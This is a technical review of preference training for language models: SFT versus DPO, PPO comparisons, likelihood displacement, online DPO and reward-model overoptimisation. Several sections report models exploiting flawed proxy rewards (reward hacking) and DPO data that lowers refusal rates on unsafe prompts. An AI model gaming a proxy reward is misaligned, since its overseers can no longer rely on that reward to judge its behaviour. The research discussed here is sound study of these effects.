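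Ouyang and colleagues report no InstructGPT run comparable to Zephyr's DPO-only result, although the Zephyr paper presents that result as a replication of InstructGPT. DPO didn't exist in 2022, and every starting policy they tried for PPO had already had supervised training. They found that labellers preferred the SFT models to plain GPT-3, which shows the value of example answers but not what happens when preference training is done without them.

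The closest earlier experiment had the opposite result. When OpenAI researchers ran PPO from untuned GPT-2 in 2019, the policy learned its labellers' preferences so well that it copied whole sentences, because the labellers liked copied text. The Zephyr result is therefore better read as a new finding about DPO, and it comes from one run on one model.

### Dividing a fixed budget between examples and comparisons

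Zephyr's two-stage run also had the advantage of about 200,000 more training conversations than the DPO-only run. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) removed this advantage by fixing the total number of training examples and varying the share that went to each stage. They tried budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples and gave 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget to SFT. For instance, with a budget of 10,000 and a 25% SFT share, they trained a model on 2,500 example answers and then on 7,500 comparisons.

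The study covers more than 1,000 training runs on the base models of Llama 3 (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). The researchers trained a separate model for each of four tasks.

| Task | Example answers | Comparisons | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Human-written summaries | The 2020 OpenAI comparisons | Win rate against reference summaries |
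| Helpfulness | Best-rated responses in two public datasets | Best-rated against worst-rated responses in the same datasets | Win rate against responses in Anthropic's test data |
| Following precise instructions | Part of Tülu 3's data | Part of Tülu 3's data | Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions |
| School mathematics | GPT-4o's correct solutions | Solutions by a fine-tuned Llama model, scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems |

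With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. As the number of examples grew beyond that, the best mix included a larger share of comparisons. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with 75% used for SFT. In mathematics, though, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

The trend towards comparisons did not hold when SFT's share fell to zero. DPO applied directly to the smaller base models brought little or no improvement on any task. With enough comparisons, the larger models improved at summarising and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. SFT alone improved models of every size on every task.

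These results are based on equal costs for an example answer and a comparison, which is roughly accurate for human labour. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a person to write an answer and $0.67 to judge a pair. When they used GPT-4o instead, an answer cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. They also recalculated the results for cost ratios from 10 to 1 down to 1 to 5. After some initial SFT, comparisons were still the better use of money unless the budget was small or example answers were much cheaper. Computing costs were minor, since training on 10,000 mathematics examples took about an hour on a graphics processor that rents for $1.75 an hour.

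### The cold start problem in mathematics

Raghavendra and colleagues call the failure of preference training from a base model the "cold start problem". They saw it on all four tasks, but it was worst in mathematics. To find out how much SFT was needed to prevent it, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples, of which 1,000, 100 or none were example answers. Even a small share of these helped mathematics a great deal, while instruction following improved more gradually. They report gains of 15–20% on tests like GSM8K from giving less than 10% of the budget to SFT.

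One of their sample questions is about a shopper called Gloria, who is choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels that together cost $5 less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The prompt specified numbered steps followed by the answer on its own line.

| Training | Average length over 50 questions | Answer to the boots question |
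|---|---|---|
| None | 289 characters | $200, with no working |
| 10,000 comparisons | 568 characters | Numbered steps that repeat, with no final answer |
| 1,000 example answers | 426 characters | Requested format, but $94 |
| 1,000 example answers, then 9,000 comparisons | 446 characters | Requested format, $104 |

The solutions in the training data averaged 457 characters. The model trained only on comparisons had learned to write long answers in numbered lines, but on the boots question it repeated the same meaningless sum five times in a row. After training on 1,000 example answers, the model set the problem out properly and made one mistake, subtracting $5 instead of adding it. Further training on comparisons corrected the mistake.

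The researchers also read 50 answers from each model and scored the final answer, step-by-step reasoning and use of the requested format separately, so a correct answer still counted if its format was wrong. The DPO-only model reasoned in steps somewhat more often than the base model, but it didn't learn the exact format, and its accuracy hardly improved. Tidying up the output would not have fixed much here, unlike in Zephyr's first sample answer.

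### Why a little supervised training helps so much

Raghavendra and colleagues explain the cold start as a distribution shift. The base model tends to answer mathematics questions with a single word or phrase, and DPO penalises the policy for moving away from the base model, so it discourages the long solutions the task requires. A small amount of SFT moves the reference policy to the right format, so DPO then needs to change the policy less.

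They tested this by lowering β, which weakens the penalty. Accuracy in mathematics rose only slightly, so the penalty seems to be a small part of the problem, at least over the range of values they tried.

The way they made the comparisons suggests a fuller explanation. Llama 3.1 8B wrote both solutions in each pair, but only after fine-tuning on 1,000 example solutions in the requested format. If most of the preferred and rejected solutions used that format, the comparisons contained little information about it, for the same reason that Zephyr's comparisons contained little about stopping. Pan and colleagues' formula leads to the same conclusion. In it, the policy that DPO aims at is the reference policy multiplied by the ratio between the preferred and rejected distributions, raised to a power that depends on β. If the format is equally common in both distributions, its ratio is 1, and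 1 raised to any power is still 1, so lowering β can't make the format more common.

This explanation can't be complete either. Under GPT-4o's scoring rules, a correct solution got five points in the right format and four in the wrong one, so some pairs must have rewarded the format directly. The DPO-only model also changed its style, though not in a useful way.

The researchers found the same cold start with KTO, which trains on single responses labelled good or bad instead of on comparisons between two. This fits the explanation from the data. If good and bad solutions share a format, their effects on the format's probability will largely cancel under KTO too.

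The design also favoured the run with 1,000 example answers. Its starting policy had almost the same training as the model that wrote the comparisons, which made it a nearly ideal reference policy for them. The DPO-only run also depended on supervised data, because the model that wrote its comparisons had been trained on 1,000 example solutions that aren't counted in the run's budget. The results are strong evidence that DPO works badly when a base model trains on a tuned model's responses. They are weaker evidence about comparisons sampled from the base model itself, where solutions with steps would sometimes be paired with one-word answers. Those comparisons could teach the model to show its working, if the base model did so often enough.

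### GPT-2 without a supervised stage

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) found a case in which DPO needed no supervised start. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 283,011 labelled pairs of Quora questions to decide whether the questions in each pair mean the same thing. In each comparison, the correct label was the preferred response and the wrong label the rejected one.

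| Training | Passes at best result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 9 | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 7 | 89.46% |
| Short SFT, then DPO | 3, then 9 | 89.77% |
| Long SFT, then DPO | 9, then 5 | 90.05% |

All four results are within 0.6 points of one another. Feng and Yang ran each version only once, so they don't treat the differences as meaningful. The best version was also trained for the most passes over the data, 14, so longer training may explain some of its lead.

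They suggest that DPO did well because its data closely resembled the supervised data. The mathematics makes the resemblance even closer than that. Their printed version of the loss leaves out the reference policy:

L = − log σ( β · ( log p − log(1 − p) ) )

Here p is the model's probability for the correct label, so the wrong label has probability 1 − p. When β is 1, σ( log p − log(1 − p) ) equals p, and the loss becomes − log p, which is the supervised loss. Feng and Yang set β to 0.2, which changes how much weight each example gets, but the target is still the correct label. If their code matches the formula, the DPO-only run was very nearly supervised training.

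The task also rules out the failures seen in Zephyr and in mathematics, because a model that chooses between two labels can't ramble, leave the question unanswered or fail to stop. In a conversation, the model can give an enormous number of responses that appear in none of the comparisons. The result is useful for classifiers but is weak evidence about chat models.

The same study tried DPO on continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, but only after SFT. With between 65 and 325 comparisons, the largest gain was 0.28 points on a text-overlap score of about 42, which is no more than the typical variation between random seeds. Training every weight had a larger effect than DPO did, giving accuracy about two points higher on the Quora task than LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only small matrices added to the model. Raghavendra and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so DPO from a base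 model, which has more to change, might do better if all the weights were trained.

### How much supervised training to do before DPO

Zephyr did best with one pass of SFT followed by three of DPO. If the SFT model had trained for more than one pass, longer DPO training made it worse. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, found the opposite when they trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in code. Each test item contains flawed code and its repaired version, and the model must find the flaw in the first and recognise that it's gone from the second. Doing five passes of SFT before DPO, instead of one, raised the score after DPO by 34.9% in relative terms. For ORPO, a method that combines supervised and preference training in one loss, the gain was 14.5%.

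Some of this gain came before DPO, because the SFT model improved with each pass. The way Li and colleagues collected comparisons may account for more of it. They sampled eight responses to each question from the SFT model and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. If a weak model gets a hard question wrong all eight times, there is no correct response to prefer, so a stronger SFT model can produce comparisons for more questions. Zephyr's comparisons came from other models, so extra SFT could not improve them. The tasks are also very different. Finding security flaws takes expertise that a small model may need several passes to learn, while chat examples mostly teach a style.

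DPO may not improve a good SFT model much. *Sequent-Prover* trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to write formal reasoning that software can check.

In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), the supervised and DPO versions of the smallest model both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. Only the DPO version solved another 25, and only the supervised version solved another 8. DPO mostly made the models more reliable. At 27 billion parameters, it raised the share of answers verified as correct by 4.6 percentage points.

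Results from smaller evaluations are mixed. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), several teams trained models on their own example answers and comparisons. One team's SFT model beat the original model on 53 of 150 prompts and lost on 11; on the rest, the two tied or both failed. Adding DPO made no visible difference, with the resulting model beating the SFT model on 15 prompts and losing on 16. Another team's DPO model beat its SFT model on 40 of the 100 prompts that came from other teams and lost on 22. Neither this study nor *Sequent-Prover* gives results for DPO without SFT.

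Feng and Pilanci (2026) say in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* that DPO needs a supervised start to work well. Their paper is mainly about an alternative to DPO that takes less compute, which they tested on six models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters. But the benchmark scores they present are for models that began with SFT, so readers can't check how much worse DPO did without it.

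Feng and Pilanci's scores for DPO depend heavily on the test, even with the supervised start. After training on UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B's MT-Bench score fell from 3.6 to 1.9, but its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.2% to 17.7%. Zephyr, which used the same base model and source of comparisons, had improved on MT-Bench. Feng and Pilanci averaged over only twenty questions per judge, which may explain some of the disagreement.

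Feng and Pilanci also print a few answers from Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO without a prior supervised stage. Asked what glucose does in the body, the model gave a clear and accurate list of its uses. They describe the starting model only as off-the-shelf, with no fine-tuning on the task, so it may already have had some instruction tuning. They also cut every answer to the same length, so readers can't tell whether the model would have stopped on its own.

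The SFT model's answer to the same question did run on. After explaining glucose, it wrote the student's label and began the student's next question. Its training data was whole conversations between a student and a tutor, so it had presumably learned to continue the conversation instead of ending its turn. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to stop only if the examples, and the tokens that count towards the loss, end where the answer should.

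## Code and safety experiments: changing the starting policy under DPO and PPO

Zephyr and the fixed-budget study both ran DPO from a base model, but neither ran PPO from one. Their results therefore can't show whether the difficulty is specific to DPO or affects any preference training that starts from a base model. Xu and colleagues ran both methods from the same pair of models. On programming problems, DPO failed almost completely without a supervised start, while PPO did only slightly worse than with one. However, PPO had an exact reward in that experiment, which ordinary RLHF projects lack.

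### Programming problems: 0.24% and 13.8%

APPS is a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, with test cases that check each program automatically. The researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, a model for code, and measured the share of problems that at least one of five generated programs solved.

| Method | From the pretrained model | From the SFT model |
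|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.24% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 13.8% | 15.1% |

The paper describes this as a change of reference model. Its safety experiment used one model as both the starting policy and the reference policy, so the starting policy presumably changed here too.

The paper also gives scores for each of three difficulty levels. Weighting these scores 1:3:1 reproduces PPO's 15.1%, and the same weights give averages for the other methods. "Iterative DPO" here means DPO on programs that the model itself wrote.

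| Model size | Pretrained, with examples in the prompt | SFT | SFT, then iterative DPO | SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.5% | 11.2% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| 13 billion | 8.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 15.1% |
| 34 billion | 12.4% | 14.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |

The SFT model scored 12.7% before any preference training, so almost all of DPO's 12.8% came from the supervised stage. When DPO started from the pretrained model, it scored far below the 8.5% that the same model reached with a few examples in its prompt. The missing examples may explain some of that gap, but DPO evidently did not teach the model to write working programs. PPO starting from the pretrained model scored slightly higher than supervised training alone.

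The APPS experiment ran PPO without a reward model. A program earned 10 points if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, so the reward stayed reliable however far the policy moved from its starting point. The result shows that PPO can improve a pretrained model that sometimes succeeds, provided the reward is reliable. This may not hold for RLHF with a learned reward, because a reward model could give the wrong scores to the unfamiliar programs that such a policy writes.

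Xu and colleagues probably also helped PPO by changing the reference policy during training. In their main PPO runs, they gradually moved it towards the current policy, and the 15.1% matches one of those runs. If they did the same in the run from the pretrained model, the penalty for moving away from that model would have weakened as training went on.

To build comparisons for DPO, the researchers sampled five programs per problem and labelled them using the tests. If all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. A weak starting model fails more often, so more of its comparisons would pair an unfamiliar dataset solution with a program it wrote itself. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers sampled new programs from the pretrained model for the run that started from it.

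Starting from a supervised model did not always prevent DPO from failing. On CodeContest, a harder set of problems, the 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems when it could generate up to 1,000 programs for each and submit ten. After one pass of DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs, it solved none and wrote many meaningless fragments. The model trained with PPO solved 22.4%.

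PPO's success also depended on its settings. Basic PPO with batches of only 64 responses lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on the easiest APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. With larger batches, normalised estimates of how good each response was and the moving reference, the score reached 44.4%.

### Safety: two supervised starting policies

The safety experiment used a learned reward for PPO, but both of its starting policies had supervised training. It used Safe-RLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues treated the more helpful response as the preferred one when both were safe, and the safer response as the preferred one otherwise.

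The safety experiments used two starting policies. The first was Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca's general instructions. The second was that same model fine-tuned further on safe responses from the preference dataset itself. Models released with Safe-RLHF scored the results, with helpfulness measured relative to Beaver, an existing chat model.

| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
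| Alpaca SFT only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Alpaca SFT, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Alpaca SFT, safe SFT, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Alpaca SFT, then PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Alpaca SFT, safe SFT, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's 16-point improvement in safety to a smaller distribution shift between the model and the comparisons. That is probably part of the explanation, but the second starting policy was also safer before DPO. The paper elsewhere gives a safety rate of 52.1% for a supervised Llama 2 7B, which is probably this policy. If so, about ten of the 16 points were already present before DPO.

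The starting policy also affected PPO. Its safety rate had almost no room to rise, but its helpfulness improved by 2.78 points, slightly more than DPO's 2.57. The claim that DPO depends more on the starting policy than PPO does therefore holds for safety in this experiment, but not for helpfulness.

The choice of comparisons mattered at least as much to DPO. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised its safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8% and its helpfulness to 2.46. Also removing pairs in which both responses were safe raised the safety rate to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86. PPO's helpfulness also fell sharply after both removals, and the model often refused to answer.

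### Why DPO can favour responses outside the data

Xu and colleagues explain DPO's weakness with a theorem about which policies each method can produce. Suppose a developer trains a reward model to the lowest possible loss and then finds the best policy for it. That policy also minimises the DPO loss, because its implicit reward matches the learned one. So a policy that exploits a fault in the reward model is also a valid solution for DPO, which means DPO doesn't avoid reward hacking.

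The reverse does not hold, because in the paper's three-response example DPO can settle on a response that RLHF rules out because the reference policy never produces it. In a real language model, where no response has a probability of exactly zero, each DPO solution is also the best policy for some reward function that fits the comparisons perfectly. RLHF could reach the same policy if its reward model learned that function. In practice it might not, since learning it could require giving an enormous score to a response nobody has judged.

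### The coverage condition

Song and colleagues turn this into a formal condition by assuming that a reward model's scores are bounded. The assumption is realistic because developers often clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning. DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound because it contains the logarithm of a probability ratio.

Their theory assumes that the reference policy wrote the compared responses. It measures coverage by the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of

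π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

For DPO, this ratio must stay below some constant C for every possible policy π, a condition called global coverage. For RLHF, the ratio only needs to stay below a constant for policies within 2R/β nats of the reference policy, which is as far as an RLHF policy can move when scores lie between −R and R.

Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO each fall short of the best achievable objective by at most an amount proportional to C·√ε, where C is a constant specific to each method. RLHF's constant is never larger than DPO's and can be much smaller. Without global coverage, DPO has no such guarantee, because its policy can move arbitrarily far from the reference policy.

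Global coverage must hold for every possible policy, including one that always gives the reference policy's rarest response, so C is at least 1 divided by that response's probability. For 48-token responses, that probability must be below 10^−225. A language model technically satisfies the condition, but C is so large that the guarantee is useless.

RLHF has a more modest limit. The formula for its best policy implies that no response can become more than e^(2R/β) times as probable as it was under the reference policy. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 485 million. The theorem itself needs a bound for every policy within the allowed KL divergence. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can also be very large, but they assume that it is reasonably small.

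Supervised fine-tuning improves coverage of good answers, which matters more in practice than the worst case, but it doesn't necessarily improve global coverage. It concentrates probability on answers, which can make the rarest responses rarer. In the bread example, an SFT model that failed to answer only once in a million attempts would have a worse C than one that failed 10% of the time, yet it would be a much better starting policy.

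DPO also works much better than the worst case suggests, because training a network on one response teaches it something about others. Song and colleagues illustrated this with 100 artificial responses described by 16 shared features. The comparisons covered only half of the responses, and the best response was in the other half, but both DPO and reinforcement learning made it more probable. When the researchers treated 500 responses as unrelated, DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered ones regardless of their quality.

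### Likelihood displacement

In the test with shared features, the preferred responses in the data became less probable while the best response became more probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call such a drop likelihood displacement, meaning that the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls while the loss improves. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

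The simplest experiments used one-token answers to prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more probable.

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next token as another, and scores each token by the dot product of the two. The DPO comparison pushes the text's vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels whatever the two words share, including most of their negative meaning, and the remainder may point towards "Yes".

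An invented example shows the effect, using vectors of two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for mildness. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), which is also the vector for "Yes". Each step adds this vector to the text's vector.

| Token | Vector | Before training | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Never | (−2, 0) | 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
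| Yes | (1, 1) | 10% | 48% | 87% |

The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 8 to 59 and then to 437, so the DPO loss falls at every step. But by the end, the model usually gives the opposite of the preferred answer.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues find that displacement is worse when the network represents the preferred and rejected responses similarly. They ranked UltraFeedback comparisons by a measure of this similarity and trained on groups of 512. Preferred responses lost more probability when the pairs were more similar, and gained probability when the pairs were least similar.

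### Does the starting policy cause the displacement?

Supervised fine-tuning can make some displacement unavoidable. *From r to Q* (2024) derives this from an identity for responses y drawn from the reference policy:

average of β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = −β · KL( π_ref ‖ π )

A KL divergence is never negative, so once training changes the policy, the average implicit reward of the reference policy's own responses must fall below zero. If fine-tuning has made the reference policy reproduce the distribution of preferred responses, those responses must lose probability on average. This constraint doesn't apply to a base model, because the preferred responses aren't typical of what it writes.

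An experiment with Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries was consistent with this. After supervised fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell during DPO. Without supervised fine-tuning, the preferred summaries' rewards stayed above zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports sharp falls for both preferred and rejected responses when DPO starts from an SFT model.

This isn't a good reason to skip the supervised stage, because fine-tuning has already made the preferred responses more probable, and they may still be more probable after DPO than they were under the base model. Song and colleagues also question the assumption behind the derivation, since developers more naturally sample both responses in a pair from the reference policy. In that case, only the average over both has to fall.

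Razin and colleagues tested the effect of the starting policy more directly by training on one comparison at a time, with and without a short supervised stage. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two points in training, averaged over up to ten prompts.

| Model | Comparison | With SFT first | Without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.89 to 0.74 |
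| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | 0.98 to 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.86 to 0.28 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.46 to 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | 0.94 to 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.99 to 0.00 |

The preferred token lost probability in every case. The fall was larger with SFT in four rows and larger without it in two, so the starting policy affected the size of the fall, but not in a consistent direction. Many of the tokens that gained probability were harmless, such as "yes" in place of "Yes".

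A starting policy that already refuses most unsafe prompts can produce comparisons that make it refuse less often after DPO. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of several hundred unsafe prompts. When only one response was a refusal, they marked it as preferred, but for over 70% of the prompts both were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

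Adding the supervised loss to the DPO loss prevented this drop. Yin and colleagues explain why with a three-response example. In it, the supervised loss reaches zero only if the preferred response has all the probability, which rules out the policy that gives 80% to a response outside the data. Keeping only the 5% of comparisons with the least similar responses worked even better and raised refusal rates above their starting level. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) connects a related "squeezing effect" to updates that lower a response's probability.

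### DPO on fresh samples

Developers can avoid some of these problems by applying DPO to new responses from the current policy. In each round, the policy generates several responses, a reward model or automatic checker labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. This is more complex than standard DPO because it requires generating and labelling responses during training.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that writes the responses receives the latest weights. It never receives them in offline training, receives them after every update in online training, and receives them less often, for example every ten updates, in semi-online training.

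They compared these versions of DPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO that compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A program checked answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored answers to real users' prompts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o judged the chat results on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks.

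| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

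Semi-online DPO did nearly as well as online DPO on most measures. In mathematics, it scored 58.9 even when the model generating the responses was updated only every 100 steps. Training with the same interval was unstable on the chat task, although Lanchantin and colleagues had not tuned the settings for it.

Online training also seems to have reduced displacement in mathematics, where the log-probabilities of the preferred responses did not fall much. The researchers think this is probably why adding a supervised loss did not help.

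### How much of the gap comes from the data

The chat results separate the effect of the data from that of the loss fairly well, because offline and online DPO used the same reward model, starting model and fixed reference policy. On three of the four chat measures, switching to fresh responses took DPO from behind GRPO to 4 to 8 points ahead of it. On the fourth, Arena-Hard judged by GPT-4o, fresh responses closed 12.2 points of the 16.1-point gap. So most or all of offline DPO's disadvantage here came from stale data, and the DPO and GRPO losses performed about equally well on fresh data.

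The mathematics results point the same way but are harder to interpret, because the researchers updated the reference policy during online and semi-online DPO but not during offline DPO. The effect of those updates is therefore mixed with the effect of the fresh responses.

Fresh data accounted for less of the gap between DPO and PPO in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, ordinary DPO scored 0.611 on a separate reward model, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so fresh data closed about 63% of the gap. In the safety experiment, iterative DPO matched PPO's safety rate of 99.9%, but its helpfulness score was −2.96, compared with 4.47 for PPO. On programming problems, iterative DPO did worse than the SFT model at all three model sizes.

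Differences in how the two groups collected their data may explain much of the disagreement. In the safety experiment, Xu and colleagues refreshed the data over only four long rounds, while Lanchantin and colleagues updated the model that wrote the responses at least every 100 steps. When every attempt at a mathematics problem failed, Lanchantin and colleagues skipped that problem for the step. In the code experiment, Xu and colleagues instead inserted a correct program from the dataset. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters more.

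Fresh responses can help a little even without labels. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty, computed on fresh responses, to DPO. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method scored 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, against 28.4% for ordinary DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, it still fell short of published results for PPO, which suggests that labels on the fresh responses matter too.

These estimates apply to models that can already answer. For a base model, fresh sampling has the same limit as PPO, because a comparison can't favour a good answer that the model never writes. Lanchantin and colleagues did not try online DPO from a base model. The 0.24% on APPS is not a substitute for that test, because Xu and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data.

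## Keeping a reward model accurate as the policy changes

An SFT model's outputs are better training data for a reward model than a base model's, but they also become outdated as reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes. Developers can collect new comparisons, reweight the old ones, choose more carefully which pairs to label, or keep the policy closer to its starting point. Of these, only new comparisons seem likely to fix a reward model trained on a base model's outputs.

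### Overoptimisation

Researchers had often seen policies whose reward kept rising while their responses got worse, but measuring this with human judges was too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised a supervised policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

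The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This is overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed these curves:

PPO: R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b d)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curves to the data. For best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it reaches a²/(4b). Halving b therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

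They suggest two main causes. Choosing high-scoring responses also selects for the proxy's random errors. This makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's but, under simple assumptions, can't make it fall. They attribute the fall mostly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep doing so where extra length no longer helps.

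In their setup, adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Later work asked how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove, for a simplified model, that the gain in true reward is at most

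σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the permitted KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K therefore grows with the logarithm of M, so doubling the number of comparisons raises K by only about 0.7 nats.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain did grow roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but log M without the square root fit almost as well, explaining 99.0%. The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, so the experiments can't separate their effects. They tested best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of samples, not reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues had found that PPO uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement,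 so the limit in nats may not carry over to PPO.

### Why more SFT comparisons may not be enough

Even a very large set of comparisons from the SFT model may not keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the reward model with the lowest average loss on the SFT policy's pairs can differ from the one with the lowest average loss on the changed policy's pairs. The standard method, which trains on the SFT policy's pairs, is therefore statistically inconsistent, meaning it can converge on the wrong reward model even with unlimited data.

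This argument assumes that no available setting of the reward model's weights matches people's preferences exactly. If one did, it would be the best choice for both policies, and training on enough SFT data would eventually find it. A real reward model can't match preferences on every response, so training favours accuracy on the responses that are common in its data.

For example, suppose that a model writes both short and long answers. The SFT policy writes a short answer 90% of the time, but after some training the policy writes a long one 90% of the time. People prefer the longer of two short answers because it tends to be more informative, and the shorter of two long answers because the longer one tends to ramble. Between a short answer and a long one, they choose each type half the time. The reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better".

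| Pair | Share under the SFT policy | Share under the later policy | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short answers | 81% | 1% | 0.012 |
| One short, one long | 18% | 18% | 1 |
| Two long answers | 1% | 81% | 81 |

The rule "longer is better" matches people's preferences on 90% of the SFT policy's pairs, so training on those pairs selects this rule, however many of them there are. On the later policy's pairs, the rule matches people's preferences only 10% of the time.

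### Reweighting the old comparisons

The last column of the table shows the correction that Ackermann and colleagues propose. They retrain the reward model on the same comparisons but multiply the loss for each one by an importance weight:

w = [ π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x) ] / [ π_SFT(y_w | x) · π_SFT(y_l | x) ]

Here π is the current policy. The weight is the pair's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the SFT policy. The probability that people prefer y_w to y_l cancels because it doesn't depend on which policy wrote the responses. The weighted average loss over the SFT policy's pairs then equals the expected loss over the current policy's pairs. In the example, the 1% of pairs with two long answers gets 81% of the total weight, and training selects "shorter is better".

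The correction needs no new labels, but it makes the estimate much noisier. If the developer had 60,000 comparisons, 600 of them would carry 81% of the weight. By a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares), the weighted data would be equivalent to only about 900 equally weighted comparisons. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models hardly beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

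Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the error that is proportional to the largest weight and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight doubles, a developer would need about four times as many comparisons to keep the same bound.

Language models produce weights far larger than 81. At a divergence of 10 nats, where a typical response has become about 22,000 times as probable, the weight for a pair is about 485 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns 485 million into 1.02. They also replace the denominator with a mixture of the two policies' probabilities, which caps each weight at 10 before flattening and about 1.002 after. Weights can fall further than they rise, but a pair that has become e^100 times less probable still has a weight of about 0.90.

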